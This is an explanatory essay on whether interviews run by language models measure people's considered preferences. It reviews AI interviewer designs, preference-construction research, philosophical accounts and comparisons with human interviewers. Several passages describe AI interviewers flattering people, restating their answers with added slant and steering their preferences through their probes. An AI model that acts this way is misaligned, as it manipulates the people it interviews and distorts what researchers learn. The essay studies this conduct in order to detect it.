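# AI interviewers and considered preferences: what interviews run by language models measure

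## What an AI-run preference interview is

An AI-run preference interview is a conversation in which a language model, called an *AI interviewer*, asks a person what they want and why. The model asks questions that researchers chose beforehand and writes its own follow-up questions, or *probes*, based on the person's answers. Social scientists began to publish on the method in 2023, and by the end of 2025 an AI company was using it to ask tens of thousands of its users what they hoped for. People who run or report such studies sometimes present the answers as what participants want on reflection, but it is not obvious that such an interview can show this.

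Suppose a woman who runs a small accounting office tells the interviewer that she wants AI to deal with her e-mail. The interviewer asks what would change if it did, and she says she could stop work at six instead of eight. The interviewer then asks what she would do with the two hours. She says she would have dinner with her children, and that time with her family is what she really wants.

Both of her answers are *stated preferences*, meaning what a person says they want when asked, whether or not they have thought it over. A *considered preference* (some writers call it a "reflective preference") is what a person wants after informed reflection and would still endorse later. Her second answer sounds more like a considered preference, but at least three different things could have led her to give it.

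Perhaps she has known for years that she sees too little of her children, and e-mail was just the most immediate part of the problem. If so, the interview changed her answer by bringing out a preference she already held, at least in outline, which is *elicitation*. Or perhaps she had never connected the two, and the conversation left her wanting something she hadn't wanted before. That is *shaping*, which means any change in a person's preference that the interview causes, whether or not she would endorse the change. Shaping isn't necessarily a fault, since a good talk with a friend does it too. *Steering* is the part of shaping that comes from the interviewer's own slant rather than the person's reflection. The second probe was worded as if she would spend the saved hours outside work. If the interviewer had asked what better work she could do without the e-mail, she might have ended up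 wanting more interesting clients, and said that this was what she "really" wanted.

The transcript would be identical in all three cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the transcript, such as what she wanted before the interview, what she says a month later, or what she tells an interviewer who probes differently. No one informed her of anything either, for instance that an office that answers email faster may just receive more of it. Psychologists who hold that people construct many preferences when asked would doubt that she had a definite wish before the interview.

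The example follows a pattern in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study by the company that develops the Claude language models. Many participants began with productivity, and other priorities came up when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would bring. A wish to automate e-mail became, "in actuality", a wish for more time with family. That phrase implies that the later answer is truer. It may well be, but the wording presupposes that the interview elicited a wish the participant already had, which still needs to be proved.

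### The parts of an AI interviewer

Each interview starts from a *question guide*, an ordered list of questions for every participant. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) shortened a guide from the American Voices Project, a programme of roughly three-hour interviews with people across the United States, to fit two hours. The questions begin with the participant's life story and later cover subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The researchers planned to predict participants' survey answers from the transcripts, and they wanted a script written by outsiders to avoid tailoring the questions to that test.

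In another approach, described in Anthropic's (2025) post launching its tool Anthropic Interviewer, researchers give Claude their research goals and their hypotheses about each group of participants. Claude drafts the questions and the planned flow of the conversation, and the researchers edit the draft. Because Claude has the hypotheses before it writes any questions, the guide can lean towards them without anyone intending it. By contrast, *SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026) withholds from its interviewer any information the system already holds about the interviewee, so that the interviewer cannot steer towards known preferences. However, the interviewee in that study is a second language model playing a real film viewer, so the precaution has not yet been shown to work with people.

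Researchers also write instructions on conduct into the model's prompt. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their model and their human interviewers the same rules: probe for detail, ask one question at a time, reword misunderstood questions, avoid judgment and leading questions, and accept a refusal to answer. Park and colleagues' published prompt has no rule about leading questions. They describe the interviewer as "friendly and curious" and tell the model not to press anyone who explicitly declines to answer for privacy reasons.

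A friendly reply can also interpret what a person has said. In a sample exchange from the study by Park and colleagues, a participant describes years of untreated depression at high school, and the interviewer replies that the time sounds "challenging yet formative", though the participant had not called it formative. In *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a reply of under ten words before each probe, agreeing with the person's answer or reflecting it back. Such replies may well keep people talking, but they could also teach people which answers are well received, which makes them a plausible route to steering. Adeseye and colleagues report high satisfaction and engagement among their 41 testers, but these results don't show whether the replies steered the testers' answers.

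After each answer, the model has to decide whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. Park and colleagues' AI interviewer moves to the next question if someone names dentistry as their profession, since that is a complete answer. If someone says they grew up in New Hampshire and enjoyed the nature there, it asks about particular trails or places.

Some interviewers also keep running notes on the person. Park and colleagues added them because language models can lose track of details in a very long prompt. From the New Hampshire remark, their system would note the person's place of birth and also that the person is "outdoorsy". The second note is an inference, and later probes build on it. Park and colleagues describe no step where the participant checks the notes. Adeseye and colleagues' model instead rates the person on a four-level scale from novice to expert after each answer and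 adjusts the next question to that level. A novice might be asked about the benefits of AI tools in daily work, and an expert about data security risks. This makes the conversation smoother, but people in the same study answer different questions.

The interview produces a transcript of both the interviewer's and the participant's words. In Park and colleagues' voice interviews, participants spoke 6,491 words on average and the interviewer spoke 5,373, so nearly half of the text came from the script and the model.

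For a large study, researchers then have a model code the transcripts by sorting them into categories. Anthropic had Claude assign each person one main wish but as many concerns as they had voiced. The accountant named two wishes, so under this rule the coder must choose one as the main wish. Coders may also infer things that nobody asked about, as when Anthropic had Claude identify people's occupations from passing remarks for a companion report on the economy. If the same family of models both interviews and codes, a shared bias would be hard to spot, because the coder would tend to interpret answers as the interviewer did. Shahabi and colleagues used different model families for their components where they could, to reduce this shared bias.

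### Two designs

Park and colleagues' AI interviewer works in a loop. It reads a scripted question aloud, a speech recogniser turns the answer into text, and a language model summarises the answer in a few bullet points, which are added to the running notes. The team calls this summarising step the reflection module. The model then receives the notes, the last 5,000 characters of the conversation and the current question rephrased as information to obtain. It writes a short assessment of whether the interview has produced that information, then writes what the interviewer will say next. Each question has a time allowance, within which the model can ask follow-up questions of its choice. It asked an average of about 82 follow-up questions per interview, though the number varied widely between people.

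Guven and colleagues split the work among three agents, which are separate uses of one model with different instructions. A classification agent decides whether the person has had the kind of experience a section of the interview is about, and whether an earlier answer has already covered the next question. A reformulation agent rewords questions when necessary to fit what the person has already said. A probing agent writes follow-up questions, using suggestions from the researchers. The interview guide provides every main question and sets the maximum number of follow-up questions for each.

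| | Park and colleagues | Guven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Voice, about two hours | Typed chat, about half an hour |
| Subject | Life story and views on society | How students seek academic help |
| Main questions | 99, always in the scripted wording | 12 open questions, which the model may reword |
| Limit on probes | Time allowance for each question | Fixed number for each question, at most five |
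| Memory | Summary notes and the latest stretch of talk | Check for questions already answered |
| Model | GPT-4o, a commercial model | OpenHermes 2.5, a small model on a local server |

Guven and colleagues restrict the model so that it asks only questions the researcher can justify on theoretical and ethical grounds. They contrast this with earlier systems in which the model invents questions under broad themes. Park and colleagues' design is somewhere between the two, because it also follows a script but gives the model more freedom around each question.

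A fixed list of questions limits steering only partly. It prevents the model from bringing up a subject of its own choosing, but both designs let the model word its own probes, and two probes were enough to move the accountant from e-mail to her family. In the design with the reformulation agent, participants may also hear the same main question in different words, which the other design prevents.

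Park and colleagues wanted a rounded portrait of each person, and Guven and colleagues wanted to know whether a model collects interview data as good as a human's. Neither team set out to find considered preferences. The interview method is general, so any reflection has to come from the interview guide and the follow-up questions.

### What the transcripts are for

The simplest use of these interviews is to report what people want. Anthropic sorted the answers of 80,508 Claude users into categories of hopes and fears and published the share in each. Anthropic says on its page about the tool that it passes such findings on to policymakers and outside researchers.

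Researchers can also use a transcript to simulate the person interviewed. A *simulation* is a language model instructed to answer as a particular person would, using information about that person. Park and colleagues gave the model the whole interview in a prompt with up to four survey questions and told it to answer as that participant would. This worked better than a prompt with only demographic facts on survey questions, but not in economic games played for real money. They had told participants in advance that the data would be used in models of this kind.

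Researchers may also use a model to combine many people's views. The model reads a group's answers and drafts a statement or rule that most members could accept. The participants may then rate or amend the draft.

An interviewer's errors matter differently depending on how the interviews are used. In a report on 80,000 people, chance misunderstandings mostly cancel out, but a slant in the follow-up questions does not, because the same model interviews everyone. Guven and colleagues raise a similar concern about models, which may have patterns of their own that are hard to detect without access to their training data, just as human interviewers are known to bias answers through their characteristics and behaviour. For a simulation, misreading even one person is a failure. When the interviews are used to write a shared rule, that rule may end up governing people whose wishes the interviewer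 steered.

AI developers already have large amounts of data on what people do, but they can use interviews to learn what this data doesn't show. Anthropic explains that its earlier research tool could analyse only what happened inside conversations with Claude, not what people did with the output afterwards, how they felt about it, or what role they imagined AI playing in their future. Shahabi and colleagues make a similar point about systems that recommend films. Ratings and viewing histories show what a person has watched, but not how they choose, for example whether they take the first film that is good enough or hold out for the best one, or how much the choice depends on mood and company.

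The accountant's case suggests a further reason. A company that counted her clicks would conclude that she was a keen user of an e-mail tool, and a team that wanted more clicks would build something that kept her in her inbox. If her considered preference is to spend time with her family, the product succeeds when she uses it less. Ratings are somewhat better than clicks, but people usually rate the answer in front of them, not the tool's effect on their week.

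Asking people also produces errors. Participants in Anthropic's first test described their use of AI as more collaborative than the company's usage data suggested, and Anthropic lists differences between the samples and mistaken self-reports among the possible reasons. Anthropic uses what it learns from studying and interviewing users to shape Claude's behaviour, its evaluations and its products, so an interviewer's slant could reach the next model and be mistaken for what users want.

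### From 2023 to 2026

Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland described interviews by GPT-4 in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* in 2023, and Guven and colleagues based the general plan of their three agents on that system. Between August and November 2023, Park and colleagues ran 35 pilot interviews, ten of them with human interviewers. In their main study, in the summer of 2024, 1,052 adults completed the interview and then took the same surveys twice, two weeks apart. In 2024, Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel released an open-source platform that lets other researchers run AI-led interviews. In 2025, Alexander Wuttke and colleagues proposed such interviews as a way to make surveys adaptive.

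Anthropic launched its interviewer on 4 December 2025 with a test in which it interviewed 1,250 professionals for ten to fifteen minutes each. Later that month, the company opened the interviews to everyone with a Claude account for one week. The results came out in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. That headline assumes the interviews measured people's considered preferences.

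In work from 2026, Guven and colleagues and Adeseye and colleagues each built an interviewer small enough to run on a university's own computers, which keeps confidential transcripts away from commercial providers. Park and colleagues have rerun the simulations from their 2024 transcripts with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, but the probes in those transcripts are still the ones GPT-4o wrote.

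## What would make an answer a considered preference

The accountant's interview may have brought out a wish or created one, depending partly on whether she already had one. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have argued since the 1960s about whether people already have preferences when they are asked for them, mostly in the context of surveys and gambles. Their positions also apply to interviews run by language models.

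### Whether a preference exists before the question

Paul Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favours the view that people construct a preference while they answer. His paper *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to compare this view with two others. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which matches the view that people's values exist but can be misread, like a body temperature. The second calls them as they are, which matches the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches are nothing until he calls them, which matches the view that preferences are constructed.

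What an AI interviewer can be built to measure depends on whether people have wants before they are asked about them. If they do, a better interviewer measures those wants more accurately. If people form their wants while answering, there may be no existing want to measure, and a different interviewer may simply produce a different one.

Philip Converse, a political scientist, gave the doubters their best-known evidence in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive rounds, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the 1956 answers matched the 1960 answers about as well as they matched the 1958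 ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views on the question and that nearly everyone else answered more or less at random. Political scientists use the term *nonattitudes* for answers that people give because they were asked, despite having no opinion.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that Converse had blamed the public for the faults of the questions. Someone with a settled view can answer a vaguely worded question either way, and once Achen corrected for this kind of error, the underlying views looked fairly stable. An AI interviewer would be useful on either account. It would elicit the views of Achen's respondents by clarifying the question, but shape the views of Converse's by helping them form an opinion on the spot.

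Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found a different kind of inconsistency, which they tested in a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets, one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the bet they would rather play and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other.

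Slovic's explanation is that the form of the answer draws attention to whatever matches it. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the money they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. In a study of public policy that Slovic reviews, 67% of people chose the road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other groups were asked to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. Both results violate *procedure invariance*, the principle that two equivalent ways of asking should put a person's options in the same order.

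The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the gambling result with experiments designed to address thirteen criticisms and possible flaws they had listed, including the possibility that people behave peculiarly around psychologists. The reversals persisted. Later teams did eliminate them, in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have uncovered a preference that people had held all along, or the market may have taught them one. Either way, someone who spends fifteen minutes telling a chatbot what they hope for from AI gets no such training. Slovic applies the constructive view to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as careers and surgical treatments, and hopes for AI seem to belong with those.

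In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff described the range between these positions. At one end is the view that people have articulated values on almost any question, and the interviewer's job is to avoid distorting them. At the other is the view that people have only a few basic values, such as caring about their health, and have to work out what these imply for each new question. In between is the view that people have worked out some parts of an issue but not others, and benefit from looking at it from several angles. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values where a topic is familiar and they have lived with the consequences. A researcher who wrongly assumes such values will record a precise answer to a question the person has barely understood, while one who wrongly assumes that people need help may push someone who already knew what she wanted.

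Some builders of AI interviewers cite this literature directly. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) relies on Fischhoff and on Lichtenstein and Slovic to justify having a language model lead users through a reflective dialogue. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an interviewer that helps people specify their own social media feed. They expect users' initial thoughts to be "vague and unstable", yet they also aim to uncover what people "actually want to see". These two descriptions are compatible on Fischhoff's middle position, but not if users construct their preferences entirely during the interview. On the middle position, a user might know that she wants research news but have no view yet on how much should come from outside her field.

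Even if the constructive view is right, an interviewer can do the job well or badly. Slovic quotes an earlier paper he wrote with Gregory and Lichtenstein, which compares good survey designers to architects building a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there. So even if the accountant had no truer wish beneath her first one, the conversation could have left her with a well-made preference. An interviewer could check by asking for her reasons, as interviewers constantly do, but there is good experimental evidence that asking for reasons can go wrong.

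### What happens when people explain themselves

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. The students tasted five jams, ranging from the experts' favourite to one ranked about forty places lower. Half of the students then wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote why they had chosen their university subject. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's step-by-step version of the procedure, the experimenter throws away the written reasons before a colleague collects anonymous ratings.

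The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports the results as correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.55 for students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had written reasons. In a second study, with 243 students choosing courses, Wilson and Schooler asked some to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than the choices of students who did neither.

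The proposed explanation draws on *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. A student who is asked why she likes a jam mentions whatever is easy to put into words, such as the lumps, and then rates the jam as if the lumps had mattered to her all along. Evaluating many attributes distorts judgments in a different way, by making the options look more alike. An AI interviewer has people do both when it asks why they want something and then goes through each aspect of it.

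One weakness of the jam study, as the MIT Press Reader points out, is that most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so their memories may have blurred. Five students in an early version explained their reaction to each jam straight after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, though five is too few to be conclusive. A more basic problem is that the study judges students' preferences by how closely they match the experts', but a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake.

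Wilson conceded this point and ran a study that let people judge their own choices. In Wilson, Lisle and colleagues' *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), 43 women students looked at five posters, two reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous posters. Some wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies. Each then chose a poster to take home while nobody watched. Among students who had not given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. The researchers telephoned about 25 days later and reached 40 of the students. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, even though they had rated them just as highly before choosing.

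Wilson and colleagues think the reasons produced a temporary preference and that the students' usual taste then returned. If the researchers had stopped on the first day, the students who gave reasons would have looked like the more thoughtful group. The sample is small, and the effect has limits. In an earlier study by members of the same team, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing them, but people who knew a lot did not. Most people asked about future technology are in the position of those who knew little.

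People can also offer reasons for an answer they never gave. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey of moral opinions. About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page to discuss three of their answers, hidden glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away a slip carrying some of the original statements and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Two of the three answers they discussed were reversed in this way.

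Participants corrected 44.4% of the reversals among the principles and 50.0% among the news issues. These figures include people who mentioned a suspicion only after the researchers had explained the trick. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the transcripts, and all three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Undetected reversals moved answers by 4.4 points on average, so few of them involved lukewarm opinions. Participants missed 31.4% of the reversals even when their original answers were at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

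Some participants may have been too polite to object. Hall and colleagues tried to guard against this by promising not to judge or argue, and by giving people several chances to admit a suspicion afterwards. Most of those who noticed a problem assumed they had misread the question, though politeness could also explain that answer. The study had no follow-up, so it can't show whether the reversed opinions lasted. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have replicated this *choice blindness* in several domains, and that people sometimes like the swapped-in option more in the seconds after the switch.

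Before participants explained an answer, the experimenter summed it up in a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that". Some AI interviewers similarly restate an answer before they probe it. If the restatement is slightly wrong, the person may well accept it and then give good reasons for it, and the transcript will read like reflection.

### Philosophical accounts

To decide whether a preference is considered, philosophers and political theorists have looked at the conditions under which a person reaches it. A firm answer or a fluent defence does not make a preference considered.

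In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls excluded from *considered judgments* those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the result. A person then compares the remaining judgments with general principles and revises one or the other until they fit, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. He was writing about justice, but the procedure also applies to personal wants. An accountant might find that her wish to stop work at six conflicts with her belief that good accountants answer clients the same day, and she would have to revise one or the other.

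Richard Brandt, among others, objected that this only makes a person's opinions consistent, and a bigot's prejudices can be consistent too. Norman Daniels replied in 1979 that the search has to be wide, meaning that the person must also weigh rival principles and the arguments and facts that support them. The person then tests a prejudice against more than their other prejudices. This is a good reply, but it makes the standard much harder to meet in a short chat, where the participant considers only their own views and whatever the interviewer suggests.

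In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, his term for repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant information. He excluded influence through the speaker's prestige or through evaluative language. Park and colleagues' interviewer called a participant's school years "formative", which would break the rule against evaluative language.

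Peter Railton's 1986 account is based on what a person would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. If Lonnie knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the 1990s that nobody could be fully informed in the required sense. To compare two lives, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and living one may leave her unable to appreciate the other. Becoming fully informed might also change her so much that she would have little in common with the person she was before. Railton's account partly answers this, because the informed person advises her actual self instead of choosing for herself, so her changed tastes needn't decide the matter. A defender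 can also require less than full information. The accountant should hear that quick replies may bring in more e-mail, but she doesn't have to experience life as each of her clients.

In *Democracy and Deliberation* (1991), the political scientist James Fishkin turned a similar idea into a procedure for groups. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts from opposing sides and then retake the survey. Fishkin regards the second set of answers as an estimate of what the whole public would think if it had a good chance to consider the question.

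Critics suspect that the second survey measures the effects of the discussion rather than considered preferences. Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to move groups that lean one way further in that direction. Fishkin and his colleague Robert Luskin reply that moderators, random allocation to groups and balanced briefings counteract this, and that the groups in their polls show no regular drift towards extremes. Their reply addresses Sunstein's objection better than it addresses doubts about the briefing. Every group reads the same material, so a slant in it would move them all in the same direction, just as a slanted AI interviewer moves everyone it talks to.

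Blair and colleagues cite deliberative polling among their evidence that reflection leads to better-defined preferences. But the comparison makes AI interviews look better than they are, because people in a deliberative poll receive facts, hear opposing experts and talk with neighbours who disagree with them, while most AI interviewers only ask questions.

### Five tests

None of these accounts includes a method of measurement, but together with the experiments they suggest five checks that researchers could run on the preferences an interview records.

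Converse's coin-tossers are the reason to test for stability over time. Researchers ask the same question again after a delay and measure *test-retest agreement*, the share of people who give the same answer. Someone who guesses between two options will match her earlier guess half the time. If a share *k* of the sample guesses and everybody else is consistent, agreement will be 1 − *k*/2. Converse's thirteen in twenty would then mean that 70% were guessing, and a figure near 100% would mean hardly anyone was. But agreement is also high if the interview changed people's minds and the change lasted, or if they never examined an old habit. And someone who keeps thinking after the interview and changes her mind lowers the figure. The delay matters too. Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue to repeat until the user confirms that her view is stable, but a confirmation in the same sitting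 can't show whether the old view will return in three weeks, as the taste for Monet seems to have done.

If procedure invariance holds, people's answers should not depend on which interviewer they get. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to interviewers with different wording, probes or underlying models and comparing the results. Similar totals are reassuring only if the interviewers differ in ways that matter, and two interviewers built on the same model may share its bias. Totals also stay the same if one interviewer pushes ten people towards an option and ten others away from it, and because each person meets only one interviewer, researchers can't see that those twenty moved. Different totals are a warning, but they don't show which interviewer is at fault, and the fault may only be a confusing question.

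*Reflective endorsement*, which comes from Rawls and Railton, relies on the person's own verdict after reflection. The accountant looks at the recorded preference, knowing how the interviewer obtained it, and says whether it is hers. She needs to know how it was obtained because Hall and colleagues' participants endorsed answers they had never given. A fair version would show her the summary, her first answer about e-mail and the probes that followed. Even then, she may endorse a preference because the interviewer steered her to it. A flattering summary makes this more likely, since few people will deny that they care about their children.

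Brandt, Daniels and Fishkin all require a preference to survive facts and arguments against it. To test this, researchers present the best case for the other side and see who changes their mind. A stubborn person passes this test without thinking about the arguments, and an accommodating person may fail it because of a bad but well-worded argument. The result also depends heavily on who writes the counterarguments. Language models can measurably change people's attitudes in conversation, so a model that argues for the other side could steer people towards it, while every preference would pass if the model argued weakly or sycophantically.

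The remaining test is whether a preference predicts later choices. Wilson and colleagues report that attitudes people express just after analysing their reasons poorly predict what they do later, so a preference that fails this test may have existed only during the interview. But a sincere preference can fail too. The accountant may want to stop at six and still be at her desk at eight because a client is waiting. A preference can also pass without predating the interview, because people sometimes act to stay consistent with what they have told someone, and a lasting push from the interviewer will show up in their behaviour as reliably as a preference they brought with them.

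A preference could pass all five tests and still result from steering, if all the interviewers shared the same slant and the person liked the view it led her to. But some of the tests detect steering better than others, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether people would prefer an AI assistant that makes decisions for them (A) or one that lays out the options (B). Of 100 people, 50 favour A and 50 favour B, but nobody records this. An AI interviewer then talks to all 100, and its follow-up questions are mostly about the time A would save. 20 people switch from B to A, so the transcripts show 70 in favour of A. A month later the researchers repeat the question, and 95 of the 100 give the same answer they gave in the interview.

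That 95% measures agreement between the answers given after the interview and those given at the retest. It doesn't take the original 50 into account, so it could have been the same if the interviewer had changed nobody's answer. Only five people changed sides, so support for A at the retest must lie between 65 and 75, and the researchers could truthfully report a large and stable majority. The retest does show, by the formula above, that about ten people at most were guessing.

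Now suppose the researchers had started with 200 people and randomly assigned half of them to a different interviewer, whose follow-up questions focus on the mistakes an assistant might make. This interviewer moves 20 people from A to B, and 30 people favour A in its transcripts. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a gap of 70 against 30 must come from the interviewers or from chance, and chance almost never produces a gap that large in groups of 100. Reliably detecting a gap of only five points would take roughly 1,600 people in each group. The researchers know that the choice of interviewer affects the answer, but they can't yet tell which interviewer is slanted or where people stood to begin with.

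If the other interviewer also dwells on time saved, perhaps because it runs on the same model under a different name, both groups come out at 70, and the researchers would probably report that they had replicated their finding.

A group that answers the question without an interview gives them the missing starting point. The result is 50, so the interview moved 20 people. But those 20 may have switched because they thought about their time for the first time and found that they cared about it. Comparison with an uninterviewed group can't distinguish such reflection from steering.

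To see why, let *r* be the number of people whom reflection moves to A, which is the same for both interviewers. Let *s* and *t* be the numbers whom the original and the other interviewer's slants move to A, with a minus sign for moves to B. The number in favour of A is then 50 + *r* + *s* and 50 + *r* + *t* in the interviewed groups, and 50 in the uninterviewed group. The difference between the two interviewed groups is *s* − *t*, so reflection cancels out. The difference between the original interviewer's group and the uninterviewed group is *r* + *s*, which combines reflection and slant. The table shows the number in favour of A in each pair of groups, first if the original interviewer's slant moved all 20 people, and then if reflection moved them all and that interviewer had no slant.

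| What the researchers do | Slant moved the 20 | Reflection moved the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again | 95% agreement | 95% agreement |
| Add an interviewer with the same slant, or the same lack of one | 70 and 70 | 70 and 70 |
| Add a group with no interview | 70 and 50 | 70 and 50 |
| Add an interviewer that moves 20 people to B | 70 and 30 | 70 and 50 |

Only the last row differs between the columns, and researchers can use it only if they know how strong the added interviewer's slant is. Suppose they get 70 from the original interviewer, 50 from the added one, and 50 from the uninterviewed group. If they assume that the interviewers' slants are equal and opposite, they will conclude that reflection moved ten people to A and the original interviewer's slant moved another ten, when in fact that interviewer had no slant. They could make the assumption safer by writing the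 second interviewer's guide and probes as a mirror image of the first's. They could also add a group that thinks the question over alone for as long as the interview lasts, though thinking alone on paper was enough to change the students' jam ratings.

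## AI interviewers compared with human interviewers and questionnaires

Researchers who compare AI interviewers with human interviewers or questionnaires mostly want to know whether a model can collect good material cheaply. They count words, grade transcripts and ask people how they liked the experience. They rarely check whether different interviewers lead people to different preferences, which would reveal more about whether interviewers steer them.

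In 2023, Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland had GPT-4 interview people to find out why so many stay out of the stock market. Many interviewees believed that investing means picking good shares and avoiding bad ones, and that this takes a lot of knowledge and experience. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) reports that what people said in the interviews predicted their choices in a follow-up survey months later.

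This makes it unlikely that the interviewees were just making conversation, but it is weaker evidence that they had considered preferences. Someone who avoids shares because she thinks she would have to pick winners might change her mind on learning that a fund can hold the whole market for her. Her answer predicts her choices because she continues to believe she would have to pick winners. Brandt requires that a preference survive learning the relevant facts, and hers might not.

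### Comparisons with human interviewers

The first close comparison, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), used only eleven interviews from a university seminar, six led by students and five by GPT-4 Turbo. All of them used the same questions about politics and democracy. The student interviewers had just heard a ten-minute talk on how to interview. Two research assistants checked every turn against the interviewing guidelines and counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview. The AI interviews were longer, at 22 minutes against 16, so the model violated the guidelines slightly less often per minute.

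The model and the students made different mistakes. Students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate an answer and check it, and for 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested an answer. The model accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on an unclear or surprising answer, and for 67% of the cases where an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it. For example, it called a respondent's definition of politics "quite insightful". Suggesting an answer could steer a respondent toward it, and praise could encourage more answers like the one praised.

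Restating an answer, which the guidelines required, can also change it. In an exchange that Wuttke and colleagues print as an example of active listening, a respondent says that Western democracies are less corrupt than other countries and mentions a recent election in Russia. The model restates this as a contrast with "less transparent elections elsewhere". The respondent had not mentioned transparency and had named no country except Russia.

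Geiecke and Jaravel had sociology PhD students compare GPT-4o's interviews with what a human expert could have achieved with the same person in a text chat. GPT-4o's instructions were never to suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme", and to explore why people hold their views and whether those views fit together. It conducted twenty typed interviews on seven topics, including housing, voting and the meaning of life. The students graded each transcript twice, on a scale where 1 meant the worst expert, 3 an average expert and 5 the best. The average grade was 2.95, and no transcript received a 5. The graders often disagreed, and the correlation between a transcript's two grades was only 0.41.

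In the summer of 2025, the researchers added four human interviewers, all PhD students or recent graduates, and had eight other PhD students grade the transcripts. The graders did not know which kind of interview each transcript came from. They graded each transcript twice, first against the best that an expert could do in a text chat and then against an expert working face to face.

| Interview | Average grade against a text-chat expert | Average grade against a face-to-face expert | Transcripts graded |
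|---|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 | 15 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 | 16 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 | 16 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 | 17 |

Each average has a standard error of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain both the AI's lead over humans in text chat and the gaps between the AI's voice interviews and the face-to-face ones. The AI's voice interviews scored about a point higher than the humans' typed ones, which is harder to attribute to chance, but that comparison changes both the interviewer and the medium. The graders also read only transcripts, so they missed much of what a person in the room can use, such as a hesitant tone or a look of discomfort.

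Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to typed interviews about seeking academic help, 20 with their small local model and 21 with one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. All the students used the same chat window and knew whether their interviewer was a person. The model took about 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans about 39, so in roughly the same half hour the model asked 31 questions on average and the humans asked 14. Students wrote 65% more text in total for the model. Their individual answers to it were shorter, at 112 characters compared with 150 for the humans, but that difference could be due to chance.

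Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions, so a lower limit would have reduced the model's lead in the number of questions asked. The total excludes four AI interviews from the first day, which the researchers discarded because the model had repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages.

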